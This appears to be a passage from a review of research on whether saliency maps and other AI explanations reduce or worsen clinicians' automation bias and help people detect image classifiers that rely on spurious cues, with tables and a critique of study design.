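- A prototype-based explanation raised clinicians' confidence in right and wrong predictions alike.
- A study of Grad-CAM found no effect on safety.

The 86% figure is alarming, but on its own it can't show that the explanations caused the compliance. Of the six studies, only the Grad-CAM one and perhaps the breast cancer one concern saliency maps, so together they are weak evidence for any general claim about heatmaps. The wider literature is weak too. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

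Clinicians can also ignore the advice. In the review's only study during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. Clinicians may therefore show less automation bias with real patients than in reading experiments. The physicians may equally have been too busy to look at the heatmaps.

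### When the heatmap comes before the diagnosis

Most experiments show the map together with the prediction. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) showed the map first. The participants, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, each judged three X-ray examinations of arms and hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. For every image, they said whether it showed a pathology, saw a Grad-CAM heatmap from a ResNet-152, and answered again. After seeing all the images of an examination, they were shown the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence together, and gave a final answer.

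The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Correct answers | Before any AI feedback | After the heatmap | After diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Everyone, pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
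| Everyone, pathology absent | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Overall accuracy was about the same before people saw the heatmaps (52.2%) as after (52.8%). In examinations with a pathology, the heatmaps lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but it recovered once people saw the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after the heatmap and again after the diagnosis, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

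A heatmap shown without the network's diagnosis is hard to interpret. A red area on the wrist may mark a fracture, or it may mark the smooth bone that led the network to answer "normal". Radiographers who took red to mean "look here" might have dismissed a fracture they had noticed elsewhere. Rainey and colleagues did not ask participants how they read the maps, so this explanation is a guess.

The recovery may be due to seeing more views rather than to the AI's diagnosis. The first two columns cover answers about single images, while the last covers answers about a whole examination, given after participants had seen all of its views. A second view of a bone often helps, but it should help whether the AI is right or wrong. From start to finish, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. This difference is the study's best evidence that people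 followed the diagnosis. Every participant saw the heatmaps, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the diagnosis alone.

The AI's confidence percentage was not a reliable safeguard either. Thomas Dratsch suggests in RSNA's announcement that showing a system's confidence could reduce automation bias, but in one of the X-ray examinations with a pathology, the AI's confidence that there was none was 99.3%.

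### A detection mark is not a saliency map

Much of the clinical evidence on highlighted regions concerns detection marks, the outlines that software draws around abnormalities it finds in a scan. These outlines are the software's output, while a saliency map is meant to explain an output such as "abnormal".

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied nine radiologists using mdbrain, a commercial program that outlines suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans of the brain's vessels. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, for example on a harmless loop in a vessel. When the marks were available, the radiologists had to look at them before the original images.

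| Response to falsely marked vessels | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: "certainly no aneurysm" | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Certified radiologists: "certainly no aneurysm" | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Certified neuroradiologists: "certainly no aneurysm" | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Residents: recommended a follow-up MRI | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The false marks swayed the residents, but the correct marks helped them more than the other participants. The residents found 69% of the aneurysms without marks and all of them with marks. The share of patients without aneurysms whom they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this difference could be chance. A missed aneurysm can be fatal, so many radiologists would accept that trade-off, and the participants said that finding aneurysms mattered far more than avoiding false alarms.

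A missing mark can be more dangerous than a false one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, in which eye-tracking cameras followed ten mammography readers as they assessed 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, with marks from commercial software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. They also fixated on these images less often and for shorter periods, but these changes were so small that they can hardly account for the whole drop.

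False marks in the same study had the opposite effect to those in the aneurysm study. Readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, rose from 21% to 39% on healthy breasts that the software had marked. On one normal mammogram, six of ten readers flagged a suspicious area when unaided, but only two did when the software showed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were still following the software.

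Whether a highlighted region is an explanation or advice depends on what would make it wrong. Suppose a classifier calls a brain scan abnormal because of a harmless vessel loop. A red spot on the loop is accurate as a saliency map, because the loop drove the output, but wrong as a detection mark, because there is no aneurysm there. A radiologist who reads the spot as an explanation can look at the loop, recognise it and reject the prediction. If she reads it as a detection mark, she has two apparent signs of an abnormality, the label and the spot, although both come from the same mistake.

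Clinicians probably use many saliency maps as marks that show them where to look for lesions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Looking again at a highlighted spot is a sensible use of advice, but clinicians who grow more confident because the AI's reading matches theirs may not have looked at the image again.

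A saliency map that clinicians see before they finish their own search can help them find a lesion or draw them away from one, no matter how faithfully it reflects the model. Researchers should therefore treat such a map as advice.

### Overturned answers and shifted estimates

Wrong advice can also influence clinicians who don't adopt it. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to a piece of information, such as a suggested number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring separately from automation bias. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate, example images and an overlay of the cells the AI had detected.

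For a first estimate $I$, an AI estimate $A$ and a final estimate $F$, the weight a person gives to the advice is

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. A DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so a case counted as automation bias only if the person's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's estimate and the person's final estimate were both on the wrong side.

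In an invented example, a pathologist correctly estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. She gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, and her estimate crosses the threshold, so the case counts as automation bias. If the three numbers were 60%, 80% and 70%, the weight would be the same, but no correct decision would have changed. Anchoring can therefore be strong while automation bias looks rare.

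Participants in the study abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But in a model of their final estimates as a weighted sum, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44, not far below the 0.55 for their own first estimates. With a ten-second limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias became no more frequent under time pressure, but the average error in the affected cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points.

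Both results need some correction. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among people who received wrong advice must be higher. On the other hand, people who estimate twice rarely give the same number, and a few would have crossed the threshold without any AI. The weight of 0.44 probably overstates anchoring, because the AI and the pathologist were looking at the same cells, and a careful second estimate would move towards an accurate AI even if the pathologist ignored it. However, Rosbach and colleagues also found a weaker but still significant pull when the AI's advice was poor, which this objection can't explain.

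Moving towards advice is also often reasonable. The AI reduced people's average error from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But it did not improve their decisions about the DNA test at the 25% threshold, where it overturned 38 correct decisions and corrected only 29 wrong ones.

Researchers don't use the terms "anchoring" and "automation bias" consistently. When a radiologist gave up a correct first reading for the AI's wrong one, Pesapane's team called it anchoring, but Rosbach and colleagues counted the same kind of switch among pathologists as automation bias. Their rates aren't directly comparable, because Pesapane's 33.9% covers only cases with altered advice and Rosbach's 7% covers every case. It's also unclear what the explanations contributed in the pathology study, because the cell overlay and example images always appeared together with the AI's estimate.

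### What experience protects against

Experienced clinicians followed wrong advice less often in all the studies that compared groups, but how well experience protected them varied greatly. False aneurysm marks had no measurable effect on the neuroradiologists. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice that came first in 41.7% of altered cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced readers chose the correct category for fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. These groups had two to five people each, so one unusual reader could change a group's result.

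The task may explain part of the variation. A neuroradiologist can see that a marked vessel loop is a loop. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about how suspicious a finding is, and neighbouring categories can both seem defensible, so looking again does not settle the choice as easily. If this is right, experience protects clinicians mainly against errors they can check in the image. When a cancer is unmarked, they have no particular place to check, and the readers from the British breast-screening service in Chen's study missed many such cancers that they had caught unaided.

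Less experienced clinicians also respond more to the map itself. Students in Rainey's study said the heatmap had changed their minds in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. But in Pesapane's study, the least experienced readers gained most from heatmaps. With heatmaps, the share of altered cases in which they followed advice that came first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

In the pathology study, people with more experience relied less on the AI, as did people who had been confident in their unaided estimates. But people who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. A clinician's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore a poor sign that she has checked it.

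Clinicians may act on a false mark even when they recognise it as false. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for a marked finding they doubted, because of the legal consequences if they were wrong. One participant added that a positive AI finding unsettles referring doctors, who expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it. The 20 test scans carried no legal risk, and on those the neuroradiologists ordered no more follow-ups with the false marks than without them.

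## Can people tell from a map that a model relies on the wrong cue?

A model can do well on every test image and still be unfit for use if it relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who has to check a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and the question is whether she can discover this from saliency maps without being told.

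To study this, researchers deliberately train a faulty model by adding a cue to the training images of one class, such as a tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty. They then show people the model's predictions with or without maps. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two common versions of the test, both of which Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016. In one, people try to identify what is wrong with a model and say whether they would trust it. In the other, they choose between a faulty model and a sound one that performs about equally well.

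The researchers also have to confirm that the model picked up the cue. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues took images without the cue that the model $f$ did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If pasting the tag into 200 X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all cues and classes.

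### Captions on photographs

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used written captions as the cue. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, taxis and cucumbers in photographs with a caption at the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network, but for the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, and concluded that a network that still did well had relied on the picture. By this measure, all four networks recognised taxis mainly from the picture, but they varied in how much they relied on the picture or the caption for cucumbers.

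Fifty crowd workers each saw saliency maps from one of two networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with random words. For each class and each kind of map (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad), they looked at four photographs and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They correctly identified which of the two mattered more in only 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. When one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind never did. They were very confident in about the same share of wrong answers as right ones.

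The true balance between caption and picture is uncertain for the network trained with correct captions. It may still recognise a taxi without a caption, even if it gives the caption more weight when both are present, so workers who said that it relied on the caption may have been right. The other network's captions were random, so it had no reason to use them, yet for taxis people saw no difference in importance between caption and picture.

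### Would you sell this model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

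One model was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed always appeared against its own background, such as a highway for pugs and a canyon for beagles. Three other tests involved more obvious faults: a model with random weights in its top layer, a model trained on random labels, and the sound model classifying breeds missing from its training data.

People rejected the models in these three tests, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge, because its predictions were probably correct on test photographs with the same backgrounds. These are the average ratings:

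| Map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify faulty models from maps. This seems too harsh for the first two kinds of map, where people rated the faulty model at least one and a half points lower than the sound one, though some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but many evidently didn't think this was a reason to reject the model.

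No group judged the models without maps, so the photographs themselves may have made people suspicious. A tester who sees a dog pasted in front of a waterfall might become suspicious of the model without looking at the map.

The maps did contain the information people needed, at least for a simpler network that the researchers trained to tell birds from dogs. All its training birds appeared against sky and all its dogs against bamboo forest, and it classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared maps from fifteen methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and left the animal blank, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a less strict standard, which also left the animal blank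 but marked the background only as strongly as the network's map of the empty background did. But when the researchers flipped the labels of some training images, a mislabelled image's map looked much like its map with the correct label, so maps may be of little use for finding labelling errors.

### Told or not told about the cue

The participants in the 2020 study did not have to name a cue. For the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and told a random half of the groups that the dog classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw only the predictions, or the predictions with one of three explanations:

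- SmoothGrad maps
- the training images that had most influenced the prediction
- scores from TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced in the paper with the captions

TCAV measures how much a concept, such as "striped", matters for a class. The tester first collects pictures that show the concept. A simple classifier then learns to separate the network's internal values for these pictures from its values for random ones, which gives a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. The score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ whose class score $h_k$ would rise if their internal values $f(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

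$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A tester who sees a high score for "hospital tag" doesn't have to spot the tag in a picture, but someone must have thought to test for tags.

Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The table shows the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
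|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations were neutral about the faulty model, while people without explanations would have recommended it. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected it. The warning did not change the median for SmoothGrad.

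The study concludes that explanations can reveal a visible cue if the tester knows of it in advance. For saliency maps, this conclusion rests on computed comparisons between maps, because the participants who saw SmoothGrad maps did not reject the faulty model even when warned. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, so they can hide differences between the groups.

### Where confirmation bias enters

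The computed comparisons covered images of dogs and X-rays. The results below are for networks that estimate the developmental stage of a child's hand from an X-ray. The wrong cue was either a tag reading "MGH" or a blurred background, and each number is the visual similarity between maps.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
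| Faulty network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty network's map and a map of the blur alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first two rows are worryingly similar. Maps of X-rays that contain a tag tend to mark the tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. Guided Backpropagation marked the tag most strongly for both networks, perhaps because its maps trace edges and printed letters have sharp edges.

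Suppose such a map is bright on both the wrist bones and the tag. Two testers could draw opposite conclusions from it, each finding what she expected. One has heard that networks sometimes rely on tags, so she looks at the tag and finds her suspicion confirmed, although the network may be sound. The other, who has no such suspicion, sees that the wrist is bright, where a radiologist would also look. She dismisses the bright tag as noise and approves the network, even if it is faulty.

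The 2022 experiment does not show that the warning led people to see a cue in the sound model's SmoothGrad maps. If it had, their rating of that model should have dropped, but the median stayed at 4. However, participants gave an overall recommendation, so the study may have missed changes in how they read particular maps.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that a tester who doesn't know the cue would also have to inspect an image that contains it, with a map for the class that the cue indicates. If 2% of the X-rays have a tag and she looks at 20 chosen at random, she has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one tag. On images without the tag, she could notice the fault only if the maps looked wrong in some other way. By the researchers' own scale, the gradient-based maps of the faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar on such images, so there was a difference to see. But a tester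 usually has only one network, so she can't compare the two.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and the paper offers a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal them. Even if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish a faulty model from a sound one, people may overlook that information.

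### An explanation designed to give the answer away

People may fail because the maps are poor. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this possibility in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with an "oracle", an artificial map made to point to the right answer. They recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. The fault they studied was mislabelled training data, and they left spurious cues for future work.

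In the first task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as "trains and buses", so it was really a car detector. Participants studied 32 photographs with both networks' predictions, then judged which network would do better on new photographs and which they would deploy. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring a large part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

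One group saw no maps. The others saw one kind of map, either only while studying the examples or also while answering the questions.

| Maps | Better network chosen | Effect of blurring predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
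| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the one without maps. With only about six people per group, the study could have missed even quite large effects. The stated margins of about ten points also seem to be calculated as if each answer were independent, which would make the results look more precise than they are. SmoothGrad had both the highest and the lowest score in the first task, so there is little point in ranking the methods.

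The oracle result is more informative. In the first task, people who had oracle maps throughout chose correctly only about three quarters of the time, even though the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right answer. Nobody had told them the rule behind the maps, and their interpretations varied widely. One participant who saw oracle maps thought a network was looking for long horizontal smears.

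Participants' written descriptions show a similar problem. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps noticed that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 3 of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 1 of the 6 without maps. In the blurring task, a simple rule would have helped: if the network had found no train or bus, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the 6 people without maps mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did, which is a large gap, although the groups are tiny. Im and colleagues suggest that people who concentrate on reading individual maps may miss simple patterns in the predictions.

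### Testing a guess about a map

A tester can also misinterpret a region that the model used. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders. The maps highlight fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and assumes that the model has learned to recognise it, but the maps show only that the region mattered.

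They propose that the tester turn such a guess into a precise hypothesis of the form "if $A$, then $B$". For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, $A$ could be that the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and $B$ that at least 80% of the map's total score lies on the crossing. The simplest test is the share of applicable images for which the hypothesis holds:

$$\text{validity} = P(B \mid A)$$

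This share depends on a sharp threshold and can hide large differences. In an invented example, two models each classify five applicable images:

| | Share of the map's score on the crossing | Validity | Median distance from the first image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85%, 85%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 40% | 10 points |
| Model 2 | 85%, 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 40% | 80 points |

Both models satisfy the hypothesis on two images out of five, but the first nearly satisfies it on the rest, while the second almost ignores the crossing there. Cinà and colleagues therefore also measure how far the explanations $e_i$ typically are from that of a reference image $e_c$ that satisfies the hypothesis:

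$$\text{MD} = \text{median}_i\; d(e_i, e_c)$$

A small median distance means the model behaves consistently. Another score measures how well these distances separate images that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't. In the image experiments, this score was bound to be fairly high, because the researchers computed both the hypothesis and the distance from the same share of the map.

The researchers applied the procedure to a network that decides whether a red shape is big or small compared with the shapes around it. The network was right 91.5% of the time, but the red shape typically received little of the total score in its SHAP maps. Even the red, largest and smallest shapes together, which determine the correct answer, tended to receive less than half. The researchers conclude that the network relies on spurious cues. The shares could also be low because the researchers ignored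 the signs of the scores when adding them up, so faint noise across a large background could outweigh a few small shapes. A second network, which detected vehicles in ordinary photographs, mostly passed the same kind of test.

Writing the hypothesis down first makes it harder for testers to see whatever they expect in a map. But they can still mislead themselves by changing the threshold or the region until the hypothesis passes, and the researchers acknowledge that results can depend on how testers formulate it. The researchers did not test whether the procedure reduces confirmation bias in people. The procedure also assumes that the maps are reasonably faithful. If the maps highlight a tag that the network doesn't rely on, the test could wrongly confirm that it does.

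A tester who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can check more directly than with a map, by pasting the tag into other X-rays and seeing whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish that their models were faulty. Maps would be most useful for suggesting cues the tester had not thought of, but the evidence that they help is weakest there. Some cues are hard to add or remove without changing the rest of the image, and for those a map may be the easiest place to start.

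### Flaws that maps did expose

Adebayo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations revealed that a model relied on a spurious cue, including the husky classifier and a 2020 study of Covid-19 detection in chest X-rays. They note that the researchers often already knew of or suspected the cue. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people without such knowledge also learned from Grad-CAM maps to predict the output of a classifier that relied on the background.

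The wrong cue in the husky example is easy to recognise for several reasons. Snow is visible and lies outside the animal, so a map can mark it without marking the dog. It appears in every picture of one class, so a tester will easily notice it. And everyone knows that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, whereas deciding whether a bright patch beside a joint is a legitimate sign of arthritis takes some medical knowledge. The blurred background in the hand X-rays shared only the advantage of lying outside the object, and the maps barely marked it. Maps may be equally unhelpful for a hip-fracture model that, according to a 2019 study, relied on the type of scanner, since a scanner can affect the whole image.

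More recent work names cues to make them easier to recognise. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can name, then bases its prediction on those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked a model's concepts as spurious or not in six debugging sessions. Testers who see "snow" listed as a reason for "wolf" don't have to work out what a highlighted patch means, but they can only reject cues that are on the list.

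## Which choices in the design of a study raise or lower these biases?

Experiments with saliency maps contradict each other partly because researchers set them up differently. Müller's 2024 review compared 68 experiments, 47 of which measured performance both with and without maps. She found a benefit in 55.3% of those 47, a cost in 29.8% and no effect in 70.2%, with some experiments showing more than one of these results.

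These shares add up to more than 100% because one experiment can have several results. If maps helped people with the model's wrong predictions, made no difference with the right ones and slowed everybody down, that experiment appears under all three headings. The shares measure how often each result occurred, not how large it was. Only 52.9% of the 68 experiments reported any statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and drawbacks may be chance differences between two averages.

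What people had to do made a large difference:

| Task | Did maps help? |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model has a bias or a bug | Mostly, though people also misread maps |
| Learn how a model tells similar classes apart | Yes, in both experiments |
| Understand why a model confuses two classes | No, in all three experiments |
| Name everyday objects | No convincing evidence |
| Tell similar species apart, or classify medical images | Usually not |
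| Learn new categories, with maps as feedback during training | Yes, in both experiments |

Müller argues that maps help when people lack only the location of the evidence, as when a model relies on the background. Maps don't help people estimate someone's exact age from a photograph, because viewers already know where the wrinkles are but can't convert them into years.

The effect of maps also depended on the task and on whether the model was right. Maps helped people judge or predict the model mostly when its prediction was wrong, probably because they reminded people that the model can fail on a picture that looks easy. When people classified the image themselves, maps helped only if the model's prediction was right, since a map of a wrong prediction directs people to the wrong features. A researcher who includes only correct predictions in a classification task therefore tests maps under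 the conditions where they help most.

The choice of saliency method had less influence than the attention it gets suggests. Of the 38 experiments with more than one version of a map, 18 found a difference in performance, 9 found none, and 11 did not compare the versions. The differences were clearest when people had to recognise an object from the highlighted part alone, but hardly anyone uses a map that way in practice. Even badly distorted maps usually did no harm. This is only weak evidence that map quality is unimportant, because no map could have helped with many of these tasks.

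### Asking what people like or how well they do

Some researchers still measure only ratings and choices, as Bhusal and colleagues did in 2026, so they can't tell whether the maps people preferred would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's preference between two kinds of explanation can reverse when the task changes. Crowd workers saw pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its answers came with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation.

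| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding for oneself: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had followed its advice. This happened in 37% of cases with similar meals and 52% with lists. People preferred the lists even though the lists misled them more often. Researchers who asked only about preference would have recommended the lists, while those who asked people to predict the AI's answers would have recommended the meals despite finding no difference in performance.

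The researchers suspect that the difference comes from effort. People who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, so they prefer ones that are easier to understand, whereas people making their own decision can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A list of ingredients may also have made the AI look more competent. These reasons are guesses, but the main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments. The experiments didn't use saliency maps, so we don't know whether preferences for maps reverse in the same way.

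### One explanation or several

Showing people maps for several candidate classes, as in HIVE's distinction task, removes most of the opportunity for automation bias, because they have to compare the maps instead of going along with a single proposed answer. But most software presents a single answer, so this design leaves out the situation in which automation bias causes harm.

The choice of photographs also matters. In a photograph with one object, a method that always marks the object looks as good as one that responds to the class. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) avoids this with 50 photographs that each contain at least two different objects. The 200 participants, from 21 countries, saw maps without the text prompt that had produced them, and learned the right answer only after giving their own. The possible answers included two objects in the picture, so expecting a map to mark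 the most obvious object does not help.

One of the 31 maps each person saw was an attention check, chosen because it covered its object very well. The researchers excluded the roughly 2% of people who got it wrong. Excluding so few can't have changed the results much, but a stricter check could remove attentive people who read maps in an unusual way.

Hiding the class names has a similar effect to hiding the prompt. If the candidates are called "class 1" and "class 2", people must rely on the maps alone, and they can't favour a map because it covers the thing named. Müller points out that this also makes a good result easy to get, because the result can then be compared only with guessing. When the names are visible, people can use what they already know, which may help or mislead them. HIVE's participants did slightly worse when they knew the true class name, although this may have been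 chance.

If people have to guess, lucky guesses raise their scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues asked participants to name a partly hidden object by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". Without the "Not sure" option, a person with no idea would guess right a quarter of the time.

### How often the model is wrong

Suppose a participant accepts every prediction without looking at it. If the model is right 90% of the time, she judges 90% of its predictions correctly. If the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, she judges 50% correctly. In general, if $b$ is the share of predictions that are right, and she accepts a share $H$ of the right ones and $F$ of the wrong ones, her accuracy is

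$$\text{accuracy} = b\,H + (1-b)(1-F)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that maps make people more willing to accept both kinds of prediction, raising $H$ from 80% to 90% and $F$ from 40% to 60%.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy if 90% are right | Accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| With maps | 90% | 60% | 85% | 65% |
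| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Two teams whose participants behaved identically could report opposite results if the share of correct predictions differed between their studies. One could find that maps improve accuracy by seven percentage points, and the other that they reduce it by five. Maps would have no net effect on accuracy if two thirds of the predictions were right. The seven-point improvement would also mean little, because people who accepted every prediction would have done better than people with maps.

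The solution is to report $H$ and $F$ separately, so that anyone can calculate the accuracy for a model that errs more or less often. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with that model, which may not be true. People who notice that half of the predictions are wrong will probably become more suspicious than they would be of a good model, so a balanced set may underestimate automation bias in practice.

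In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples. Participants who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not.

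The network was right on 42.9% of the test photographs, but participants expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its successes, 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. If 90% of the photographs had been successes and the rest had been divided equally between the two kinds of error, the same participants would have scored about 76%. They would have seemed to understand the network well, although most of that score would have come from expecting the network to see what they saw.

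### What the maps are compared with

Researchers can more easily find a benefit from saliency maps when they compare them with a weak alternative, and the weakest alternative is guessing. Müller lists four experiments in which people with maps did better than chance overall or in some conditions, but not in every condition. People with maps usually did no better than the AI working alone. When researchers compared ordinary maps with an extended version or another kind of explanation, the ordinary maps did worse in 76% of 25 experiments, but many of these researchers were testing a method they had invented.

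A study can measure the effect of a map only if the comparison group sees everything except the map, including the prediction. Müller had to leave out several experiments on finding targets in images because they compared people who had a prediction and a map with people who had neither. This is unfortunate, since a map should help people find targets. Older research on visual inspection shows that correct marks improve people's performance and wrong marks worsen it.

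The comparison group might also see the model's confidence score, which takes no extra work to produce. Adding maps to such scores sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023), maps even led people to agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

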